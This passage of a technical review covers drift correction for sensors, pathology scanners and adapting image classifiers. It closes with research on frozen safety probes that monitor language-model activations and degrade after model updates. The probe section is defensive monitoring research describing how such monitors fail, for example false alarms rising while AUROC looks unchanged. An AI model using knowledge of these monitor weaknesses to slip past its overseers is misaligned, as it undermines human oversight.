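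Piecewise direct standardization worked best with many transfer samples and its widest window, which covered 13 of the 18 signals. On one device, adding that device's labelled samples to the training data without the correction still worked better. The correction also saved few samples, because 40 transfer samples are nearly as many as the 48 that trained the original classifier.

Both forms of standardization needed samples from before and after the meal. When Jaeschke and colleagues used only fasting samples, direct standardization failed, and piecewise standardization helped slightly, but only with a window of one signal. This may be because, as in the two-sensor example, a full matrix fitted to one category can distort the other, while separate factors for each sensor do less damage. A diagnostic device that needed samples from both categories would require breath from sick patients on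 every new unit. Results also got worse when the transfer samples on the two devices came from different breaths instead of the same person moments apart. Another method in the study, which compared the devices in a smaller set of combined features, worked with fasting samples alone but needed many of them.

The study has a similar weakness to the wind-tunnel recordings. Everyone gave the fasting sample first and the after-meal sample hours later, so the two categories also differed in time of day. The team divided each reading by a room-air baseline, which should remove some of the sensors' drift over the day. But without a group that skipped the meal, it is hard to know how much of the AUROC of 0.89 comes from differences in breath rather than from the remaining drift.

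### Synthetic urine and the choice of samples

Another solution is to manufacture the transfer samples. *Development of a Calibration Transfer Methodology and Experimental Setup* (2025) describes synthetic urine designed to produce nearly the same sensor responses as real urine. The team searched 70 articles for the volatile compounds in urine, estimated which would be most abundant in the vapour, and adjusted the recipe until its readings overlapped with those of human samples. They kept three recipes.

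The classifier had to distinguish plain human urine from urine with added acetone or 4-heptanone. The urine came from six pooled batches, each from about 15 people. The researchers divided the sensors from three test chambers into four nominally identical arrays, trained a classifier on one and used direct standardization to transfer it to the others. They also transferred a model between pairs of arrays, with each pair containing every sensor type twice. The original models were right 79% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

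| Transfer | Accuracy without correction | Best accuracy with correction | Transfer samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array 1 to array 2 | 37% | 80% | 15 |
| Array 1 to array 3 | 41% | 78% | 19 |
| Array 1 to array 4 | 55% | 75% | 12 |
| Arrays 1 and 2 to arrays 3 and 4 | 55% | 77% | 8 |

The corrected figures are probably too high. The team added transfer samples one at a time and kept the number that gave the highest accuracy on the same urine measurements used for the final score. An operator in a clinic would have to choose the number in advance. The best result is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 93%.

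The comparison between ways of choosing samples is more convincing. Random choice had the same advantage, yet it exceeded 70% accuracy in only one of 16 cases. The Kennard–Stone algorithm did much better, as did another systematic method, which combined two extreme samples with several from the densest part of the data. Using all three recipes together generally worked better than using one, which fits the finding that transfer samples have to vary in more than strength. Doubling the sensors also reduced the number of samples needed, perhaps because the oddities of any single sensor matter less.

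### Removing the direction of drift

Component correction uses a reference gas that the operator measures repeatedly as the sensors age. Since the gas stays the same, any change in its readings must come from the instrument or its surroundings. Principal component analysis finds the direction p, a vector of length one, along which those readings vary most. The correction then removes that direction from every new reading x:

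x_corrected = x − (x · p) p

Component correction assumes that drift moves the readings for every gas in the same direction, and it can work well when that is roughly true. Rudnitskaya describes an experiment by Artursson and colleagues, who measured hydrogen, ammonia, ethanol, ethene and their mixtures for two months. They used a mixture of all four gases at average concentrations as the reference. Component correction improved classification more than rescaling each sensor did.

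Removing a direction also removes any information that lies along it. In the earlier example of the poisoned array, the reference readings would change only in sensor 1, so p would be (1, 0). The correction would set sensor 1 to zero for every sample, leaving (0, 1) for gas A and (0, 2) for gas B. Gas A at double strength would then give the same reading as gas B.

It would be even worse if sensor 1 lost signal while sensor 2 gained the same amount, so that p was (0.71, −0.71). The two gases' patterns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), differ along exactly this line. The correction would remove the drift, but it would also turn both patterns into (1.5, 1.5), making the gases indistinguishable.

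Orthogonal signal correction is meant to avoid this by removing only variation that is uncorrelated with the training samples' labels. That protects the differences between the training categories, but if drift runs along one of those differences, the method leaves it in place. And if the operator later adds a new odour, the method may already have removed the variation that would have distinguished it. The order of the training measurements matters too. In the wind-tunnel data, each gas was measured in its own period, so drift was correlated with the labels and the method would probably have kept some of it.

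Padilla and colleagues, whose experiment Rudnitskaya summarises, compared component correction with orthogonal signal correction on 17 polymer sensors exposed to ammonia, propanoic acid and butanol over ten months. They fitted everything on the first 15 days. Without correction, later accuracy ranged from 64% to 93%. Both methods clearly improved it, and by similar amounts, to 78–97% with component correction and 80–98% with orthogonal signal correction.

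These methods need no new labelled samples of each odour after the initial period, but they need a long series of measurements to find the drift. Rudnitskaya says this typically takes several weeks, and the correction may then go out of date. In an experiment with ten metal-oxide sensors and four spices, corrections based on at least five days of data kept accuracy at 95% for up to ten further sessions, compared with 70–80% for uncorrected data. The benefit shrank over time.

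### Learning from a few exposures

An operator might discard the old model and train a new one if a classifier could learn quickly enough. In *Online gas classification at the edge*, Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026) built a classifier modelled on the insect olfactory system. It first combines the sensor readings in thousands of fixed, random ways and keeps only the strongest results. A layer of on-off connections then links these results to the names of the gases. Training switches on connections between the strongest results and the correct name.

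The team exposed eight metal-oxide sensors to ethylene, methane and carbon monoxide in random order, for 20 seconds at a time. The sensors did not have time to settle, so each response also depended on the previous gas.

| Labelled exposures | Per gas | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 21 | 7 | 80% |
| 48 | 16 | 87% |
| 105 | 35 | 89% |

With one exposure per gas, the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on which exposures it received, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. After 48 exposures, accuracy was within a few points of its peak. A conventional non-linear classifier reached 94% after training on 600 exposures.

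Pina and colleagues present this as a promising route to recalibration in the field, but they tested only whether the classifier could learn from scratch, with one set of sensors and one concentration, and not whether it could recover after drift. The learning rule may make recovery harder because it switches connections on and never off. Unless the operator erased the memory first, the patterns from the unaged sensors would remain alongside the new ones. With fast learning, accuracy already fell when the team trained for too long, because the stored patterns began to overlap.

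### A reference slide for pathology scanners

Pathologists increasingly examine tissue as digital images, and different scanners reproduce the same stain in different colours. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025) tested a way to correct this using a glass slide with patches of stained material whose true colours have been measured with a laboratory instrument. Scanning the slide shows how a particular scanner distorts each colour, and software uses the result to correct every image from that scanner. The procedure resembles direct standardization, although that comparison is an inference. It has the practical advantage of needing no tissue samples from the new hospital, because the patches' true colours are already known.

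The researchers trained an AI system to detect and grade prostate cancer on 3,651 biopsy slides from a single scanner. They tested it on 1,161 slides from three hospitals, each with a different scanner. The table shows how well the AI's grades agreed with those of pathologists, measured by weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two pathologists typically reach between 0.5 and 0.8.

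| Hospital | Test slides | No correction | Reference slide | Stain matching | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska, Sweden | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Stavanger, Norway | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.281 | 0.623 |
| Aarhus, Denmark | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.368 |

The last two columns show software methods that adjust each image's colours to match a reference image or set of images. They improved agreement at some hospitals and reduced it at others. The generative network did worst at Aarhus, where it had only 30 slides to learn from, compared with 368 at Stavanger. The reference slide never reduced agreement, but the gain at Aarhus was too small to be statistically significant.

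At Stavanger, the uncorrected system found cancer in only 51.8% of the 251 slides that contained it. With the reference slide, it found 90.4%, reducing missed slides from 121 to 24, while false alarms rose from 2 to 25 among 609 benign slides. The AUROC changed by less than 0.02 at every hospital. The uncorrected system could still rank cancerous slides above benign ones, but its scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold for reporting cancer. Moving the threshold might have recovered much of the loss in detection, as slope-and-bias correction does for a concentration, but that would have required labelled slides from each hospital.

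The reference slide also helped a system based on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many kinds of tissue image. Agreement at Stavanger rose from 0.547 to 0.670. The gains at the other two hospitals were about 0.02 and 0.04, and neither was statistically significant. More varied training therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Ji and colleagues retrained the system on corrected images before testing it, so both the training and test images had standard colours. These results therefore do not show that the slide can repair an AI system already in use. A hospital that corrected only its new images and kept a model trained on uncorrected ones might get a different result. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the slide. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system* is a study protocol for a further test on prostate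 biopsies.

The slide corrects only the colour variation that the scanner introduces. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* (Inoue and Yagi, 2020) lists five sources of colour variation, including specimen thickness and staining, both of which affect the tissue before it reaches the scanner.

The reference slide can also age, and each one lasts for 100 uses or 12 months. According to the earlier version of the paper (Ji, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), the team used one slide at three sites between June and October 2020, then a new one at Stavanger in November 2021 so that ageing would not affect the colours. On two of the scanners, more than a year separated the biopsy scans from the scan of the reference slide, and agreement at Karolinska still more than doubled. This suggests those scanners were fairly stable, but the team did not follow any scanner over time, so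 it remains unclear how often a hospital should repeat the calibration.

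## Experiments with systems that adapt without labels

Some researchers have tried to do without new reference samples altogether. If the sensors change slowly, each new reading should resemble recent readings of the same odour, and a classifier might follow the drift using only its own answers. The procedure is a loop:

1. Predict the label of a new reading.
2. Accept the prediction as the true label.
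3. Adjust the model slightly to fit that reading and label.
4. Repeat with the next reading.

A correct label in step 2 helps the model keep up with the drift, but a wrong one makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Theorists have proved that no such method can handle every possible change, but experiments can show which changes cause problems in practice.

### Prototypes that follow the readings

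The earliest attempts used self-organizing maps. A map is a grid of units, each holding a prototype, which is a typical set of sensor readings. When a reading x arrives, the unit with the closest prototype wins, and its prototype w moves towards the reading:

w_new = w + a h (x − w)

The learning rate a lies between 0 and 1, and h determines how far the winner's neighbours on the grid move with it. If a × h is 0.1, a prototype at 2.0 moves to 1.98 after a reading of 1.8. Learning usually stops after training, but an adaptive map continues to update at a small learning rate. Marco Colás, Ortega Mansilla and colleagues (1998) used tin-oxide sensors and a self-organizing map to identify gases with an error rate below 3%. They also investigated an adaptive map for correcting drift.

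If all odours share one self-organising map, a long run of one gas can overwrite the prototypes of the others. *Dynamic clusters recognition with multiple self-organization maps* (2002) therefore gave each odour its own map, and reported stable long-term behaviour without outside help. *Drift counteraction with multiple self-organising maps for an electronic nose* (Distante, 2004) described a version that automatically starts retraining when the distances between readings and prototypes change.

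Separate maps can become outdated because each one learns only when its odour is present. *A Novel Retraining Method of Multiple Self-Organizing Maps* (Liu, Chaibou and Huang, 2013) describes fifty tests run over one month, ten with carbon monoxide, then fifteen with formaldehyde, then twenty-five more with carbon monoxide. Every test included clean air, so the clean-air map kept learning, but the carbon monoxide map learned nothing during the formaldehyde tests. When carbon monoxide returned, the network labelled every reading of it as clean air.

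Another kind of adaptive network, which can create new categories, still recognised 94.8% of the carbon monoxide readings in the last phase, but it classified all the clean-air readings as a new gas.

Liu and colleagues solved the problem by updating all the categories together. Whenever one category's stored reading moved, they moved the others by 40% of that shift. The network then labelled all 7,200 test readings correctly. But those readings came from 48 tests, and many were taken one second apart, so they provide much less evidence than 7,200 independent readings would.

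The method also assumes that drift affects different gases similarly. In the earlier two-sensor example, gas A reads (2, 1) and gas B reads (1, 2) until sensor 1 loses 70% of its sensitivity. Suppose only gas B is present during this loss. Its prototype follows the readings to (0.3, 2), while gas A's stays at (2, 1). When gas A returns, it reads (0.6, 1), which is 1.40 from its own prototype but only 1.04 from gas B's, so it is labeled gas B. Moving gas A's prototype by 40% of gas B's shift reduces the 1.40 to 1.12, which is still more than 1.04. Moving it by 60% reduces the distance to 0.98, and the label is correct. The readings don't show which percentage to use while gas A is absent.

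Frequent samples of every gas don't help if two categories drift across each other. Suppose a single signal separates the gases, with A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, and each prototype moves all the way to the latest reading assigned to it. Ageing then lowers A's signal by 0.3 at each step and leaves B's unchanged. At each step, the system receives one sample of A and then one of B.

| Reading for A | Label for A | Reading for B | Label for B |
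|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | A | 1.0 | B |
| 1.4 | A | 1.0 | B |
| 1.1 | B | 1.0 | B |
| 0.8 | B | 1.0 | B |
| 0.5 | B | 1.0 | A |

At 1.1, gas A is closer to B's prototype than to its own, so the network labels both gases B. At 0.5, gas A pulls B's prototype down so far that the next sample of B is closer to A's old prototype at 1.4. The labels are now swapped, and if the drift stops there, every later label is wrong even though every reading matches a prototype exactly.

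Di Carlo and Falasconi point out two further limits of adaptive networks. A sudden jump in the readings immediately invalidates the model, even if little time has passed, and they knew of no automatic way to choose the learning rate.

They describe an alternative from Di Carlo's own research, which corrects the readings and leaves the classifier unchanged. It replaces the readings X with X + XC, where C is a matrix of correction factors. For each group of readings, the software applies the current correction, classifies the results, and searches for a new C that brings each reading closer to the centre of its assigned category. It then classifies the readings again. The two consider this method more robust to jumps. But if the first round of labels is wrong, the search moves readings towards the wrong centres even though its measure of success improves.

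### Matching the statistics of old and new data

Domain adaptation works on whole batches of readings. It looks for features whose statistics are similar in the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, so that a classifier trained on the old features also works on the new ones. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = ‖ mean of φ(x_old) − mean of φ(x_new) ‖²

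Here φ converts a reading into features. If φ leaves the readings unchanged, this is simply the squared distance between the two averages.

Matching averages can make classification worse when the mix of gases changes. With equal numbers of readings from gases A and B, the average reading in the two-sensor example is (1.5, 1.5). If a later batch contains only gas A, its average is (2, 1) even if the sensors are unchanged. Shifting the batch to restore the old average would put every reading on the classifier's boundary.

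Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation*, reduced this problem by matching each gas separately. Since the new readings have no labels, the method sorts them by the classifier's own predicted probabilities, which brings back step 2 of the loop. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *TDACNN*, object that alignment methods usually need new samples of every category, which are hard to get, so their network trains only on old data.

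Zhang and Zhang used a few labels, between 20 and 50 from each new batch. The table compares results on the San Diego data. The averages are weighted by batch size, and the 50-label average is calculated from the published results for each batch.

| Method | Labels from the new batch | Average, batches 3–10 | Batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TDACNN* | None | 64.6% | 50.9% |
| Zhang and Zhang | 20 | 74.3% | 57.4% |
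| Zhang and Zhang | 50 | 81.8% | 59.5% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | None for training | 83.2% | 66.8% |

There are reasons to doubt that a method without labels really outperformed one with 50. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained on batches 1 and 2, whereas Zhang and Zhang started from batch 1 alone. The 2024 team also used different settings for each new batch, with learning rates from 0.00075 to 0.009 and one to three layers in the shared part of the network. An operator without labels could not compare the accuracy of such settings. If the team chose them by their accuracy on the new batch, labels influenced the result, and 83.2% overestimates the accuracy of a device in use. The team also reported 93.96% accuracy on its own eight-sensor device over 30 months, but with only three categories: carbon monoxide, hydrogen and mixtures of the two.

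The method with 50 labels has practical problems too. In batch 4, the smallest, the labels cover nearly a third of the measurements. Zhang and Zhang also chose which readings to label by comparing all the readings in the batch, starting with the two farthest apart. In the field, the air that produced those readings would usually be gone by the time the batch was complete.

### A network modelled on the olfactory system

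*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, from August 2026, describes a network that adapts after every sample, without needing to store a batch. It converts sensor readings into timed pulses (spikes). For a 36-channel array, 36 units modelled on the brain's mitral cells exchange spikes with 900 units modelled on its granule cells, and the connections strengthen or weaken depending on the timing of the spikes. The resulting pattern goes to a reservoir, a network of 300 units with fixed internal connections and adjustable output weights. The network picks the odour with the highest score and adjusts the output weights as if that odour were the true label.

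The researchers tested the system in simulations of gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt change. Each simulation had 50 stages, with one sample of each of five odours per stage. The network trained on the first ten stages and adapted without labels during the other 40. It was more accurate than a reservoir alone, even when the reservoir was enlarged to match the network's total of 1,236 units. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

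Every odour appears in every stage, so the test avoids the condition that made the separate maps fail. Each stage also has only five samples, so a single error changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. The researchers scored each stage after the network had adapted to it, so the results do not show how well the network would have labelled the samples as they arrived.

The comparison on the San Diego data used only the best-performing gas for each method. A classifier that labeled every sample as ammonia would score 100% on that measure. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that a method had started giving every sample the same label, the failure that researchers have documented most thoroughly in image classifiers.

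### Image classifiers that collapse

Test-time adaptation updates an image classifier while it is in use, for example when fog or a dirty lens changes its images. One simple method only recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals, starting afresh with each batch of images. A more ambitious method, Tent, also changes some of the network's weights to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

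H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is high when the probabilities p_i are spread over many categories and zero when one category has a probability of 1. Reducing entropy makes the classifier more confident, whether or not its answers are right. A classifier that gives every image the same label with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how methods perform over long periods. They built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of distortion gradually replaced another. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the original, unadapted model. The table gives accuracies on the usual test, on the long streams of medium difficulty, and averaged over all five of their tests.

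| Method | Usual test | Long, medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Recalculated statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% | 19.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| ETA with periodic reset | 46.5% | 38.9% | 37.9% |

ETA, which learns only from confident and varied predictions, did extremely well on the usual test but failed on the longer one. CoTTA collapsed even though it restores a small share of the original weights at every step. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and it was the only recent method that kept scoring higher than the unadapted model. With a different type of network, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, while the unadapted model scored 42.0%.

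The best method restored the original weights after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. It works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so accuracy recovers soon after each reset. Press and colleagues used labelled images to choose the interval, but these had kinds of distortion that did not appear in the main tests.

Later research confirms the danger of collapse but does not confirm that periodic resetting is the best remedy. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many methods on the same streams in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*.

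| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA (2022) | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic reset | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA (2025) | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID with adaptive reset (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

ROID continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones and did not collapse. Periodic resets helped it on the hard streams but slightly reduced its accuracy on the others. In a variant of the hard test with distortions of unpredictable length, resets reduced its accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%. Newer methods are not necessarily safer. Adding COME, a training objective from 2025, to ROID reduced its accuracy to 0.12%, close to chance for 1,000 categories. The figure for ETA on the medium streams differs greatly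 from the 1.1% in the 2023 test, so details of the software or set-up evidently matter.

Lim and colleagues' adaptive method resets only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few categories. It starts with the layers nearest the output and resets more of the network when the concentration is more severe. They chose its settings on a small, set-aside part of a hard stream, which gave it some advantage on the benchmark. It still mislabelled nearly four in five images on the hard streams.

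Resetting would probably work less well for an ageing electronic nose, although this is an inference. The original model's accuracy stays roughly constant throughout the image streams, so each reset returns to an equally good starting point. A permanently damaged sensor keeps moving further from its original state, so restoring the first classifier after three years would bring back boundaries that no longer fit any of the gases.

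### Gradual change and missing labels

The case for adaptation is still strong in some settings. Press and colleagues note that real changes, such as nightfall or dust settling on a camera, are often smooth. Zhang and Zhang argue that regularly collecting and labelling new gas samples is too laborious to be realistic. If nobody can supply labels, the alternative to adaptation is to keep using an old model that may already be failing. Adaptation also produced large gains in the image tests, where recalculating the statistics alone raised average accuracy from 20.5% to 28.9% without carrying errors from one batch to the next.

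But gradual change is not enough to keep adaptation working. Most methods collapsed on the image streams even though the images changed smoothly, because small errors accumulated over millions of images. The carbon monoxide map, which missed the intermediate steps, also failed despite smooth drift.

### When adaptation hides a failure

Adaptation can also make the signals that might reveal an error unreliable. Tent trains the classifier to be confident, so high confidence afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy. A self-organizing map moves its prototypes towards the readings, so a small distance between them no longer shows that the category is right. Press and colleagues found that a network's weights kept growing under training like Tent's, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

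How heavily predictions concentrate in a few categories is a better signal. Lim and colleagues found that it followed accuracy closely on the hard streams, with a correlation of 0.88. They acknowledge that, without labels, collapse looks the same as a stream that really contains only a few categories. In their tests, unnecessary resets did little harm and could even help. But for an electronic nose that meets one odour for weeks, an unnecessary reset could discard a correct adjustment. The signal would also miss the error if the system identified each of two gases as the other.

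Lim and colleagues keep a copy of the original model, measure how often it disagrees with the adapted model, and use the result to control how strongly the network adapts. In the two-sensor example, suppose sensor 1 has 30% of its sensitivity left and the adapted classifier has learned to label both gases correctly. The original classifier labels everything B, so the two disagree on half the samples. They would also disagree on half the samples if the sensors were working properly but faulty adaptation had made the new classifier label everything B. In that case, the original would be right. One reference sample of gas A would show which classifier to trust.

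## Experiments with frozen classifiers on updated neural networks

In the adaptation experiments, the classifier changed to follow its inputs. Some safety classifiers for language models stay fixed while a developer replaces the network that supplies their inputs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it computes several thousand numbers, the activations, for every token. A probe takes the activations x from one layer and position, or an average over several positions, and computes a score:

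score = w · x + b

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the offset b. If the score reaches a threshold, the system flags the prompt. Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and very little computing. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that research on probes informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

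In the earlier comparison with an electronic nose, the network corresponds to the sensor array and the probe to the odour classifier. An update changes the activations for the same prompt, but a frozen probe keeps its old weights and threshold. The experiments cover four kinds of update:

- Quantization stores the network's weights with fewer bits, to save memory.
- Fine-tuning trains the network further on new examples. A cheap form called LoRA trains only small added matrices, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized network.
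- Distillation fine-tunes a network on text written by a stronger one.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the network for good outputs, such as working code.

### Fine-tuning and stale probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze them. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan then applied twelve model updates and measured how far the probes' AUROC fell.

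| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of cases | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

How often the probes degraded also depended on the property they detected. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when a model's safety behaviour was fine-tuned, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade the probe for it.

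These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 2,520 cases combine models, probes, layers and random subsamples, and the fine-tuned cases come from only four kinds of fine-tuning on two models.

The updated activations still contained most of the information. When Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cases, the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The aged sensors in San Diego behaved similarly.

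Retraining recovered less in another experiment. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt listed several names with a task for each, added some distracting text and then asked for one name's task. A probe at the last token of the question had to identify that task. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714 overall. Accuracy also fell for probes retrained at each checkpoint, but only to 0.792.

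Refitting therefore removed only about half of the loss. The rest may have occurred because the model held the information less clearly, or because the information had become harder for a simple probe to extract. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also tested memory for a list, so it gives only indirect evidence about probes for harmful requests.

### Probes that carried over

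Other probes still worked after much heavier retraining. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests. These models had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words such as "kill".

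On XSTest, with the tested prompt types held out of training, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a separate benchmark, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results do not rule out small losses, because the confidence intervals for the distilled models extend down to −0.045 and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow.

The activations had nevertheless moved a long way. The direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones had rotated by 17° to 35°. If each class formed a round, bell-shaped cloud of equal spread, and a probe lost separation only through this rotation, it would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was 35.1°, so the probe would keep 82%. A probe trained on that model reached an AUROC of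 0.930, so the old probe should reach about 0.886 under these assumptions. It actually reached 0.897.

Even a large rotation therefore lowers AUROC only a little, and this one lowered it slightly less than predicted. One likely reason is that a probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weights w. If w is (1, 0), activations that move from (2, 1) to (2, 3) turn by about 30°, but the score stays at 2.

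Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared positions within the same prompts. His probes classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, and he moved them between six base models and their fully trained assistant versions. He measured separation with d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

After transfer, the probe lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth when applied to the tokens of the text itself. When applied to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

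The first result is weaker than it looks because, on two of the three text collections, most probes had reached the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed, so small losses would not have shown. The third collection, of short chat messages, was harder, and the largest loss on it was still only 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads, whereas Tsatsos kept the base model's scaling. Laubrock's rescaling removes simple shifts that a completely frozen probe would be subject to.

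### A fixed threshold can fail while the ranking survives

An update can also shift the scores of harmless prompts across a probe's threshold without changing the AUROC, much as new scanners shifted the pathology system's scores relative to its fixed threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

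Shire and Kim found a case almost this large. They set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested them on 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates again with a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in total. In the worst test, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

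In the first phase, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the experiment cannot show which difference made the changes in the false-alarm rate milder in the second phase.

Tsatsos's results show the same problem. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. An auditor who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the probes had transferred almost perfectly.

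To repair a probe, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the probe's threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. In the first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts also helped identify damaged probes. In the first phase, across layers, a check that estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the prompts' scores caught 92% of the damaged probes and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the damaged probes.

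The check needs no new labels, but it does need prompts already known to be harmless. These serve as reference samples, much like the clean air in a zero check. Testing whether the probe still catches harmful requests requires stored harmful prompts and is the counterpart of a span check.

### What separates the cases

The table sets out the main transfer results. They use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

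| Study | Update | Property | Where the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization | Four safety properties | Last prompt token | AUROC almost unchanged |
| Duan | LoRA, QLoRA | Four safety properties | Last prompt token | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about half of cases |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Reinforcement learning on code | Task listed for a name | Last token of the question | Accuracy fell by 0.150 |
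| Tsatsos | Distillation, chat training | Unsafe request | Average of last eight tokens | AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 |
| Laubrock | Full assistant training | Human or AI author | Tokens of the text | d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average |
| Laubrock | Full assistant training | Human or AI author | Last prompt token | d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in upper layers |

Token position is probably a large part of the explanation. Laubrock's comparison is the cleanest because it varied only the position and kept the models, updates and texts the same. In these models, each token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations for a text cannot depend on a question that follows it. The activations at the last token prepare the answer, which assistant training is meant to change. The probes that went stale in the other studies also read the last token. Tsatsos averaged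 over eight tokens and supplied the prompts as raw text, without the markers that introduce a chat model's reply, so his probes mostly read the request.

Token position cannot fully explain the different results, because Duan's probes always read the last token and still worked after quantization. Quantization is meant to preserve what the network computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. The property a probe detects also matters. Duan's most stable probes detected requests the model should refuse, and they used XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest.

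But probes trained on XSTest can still degrade. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples lowered the probes' AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.10. The amount of training is evidently a poor guide to how much probes degrade, since the probes in the distillation experiment lost almost nothing even though the distilled models had trained on 800,000 examples.

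The name of the training method also doesn't reliably predict whether a frozen probe will keep working. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha also studied reinforcement learning, but their frozen probe deteriorated steadily.

Duan built a statistical model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses for kinds of update missing from its training data, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. It was hardly better than the table for a neural network missing from its training data. Such predictions can help a developer decide which probes to check first, but the evidence supports testing each probe directly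 on the updated network.

### Shared prompts as transfer samples

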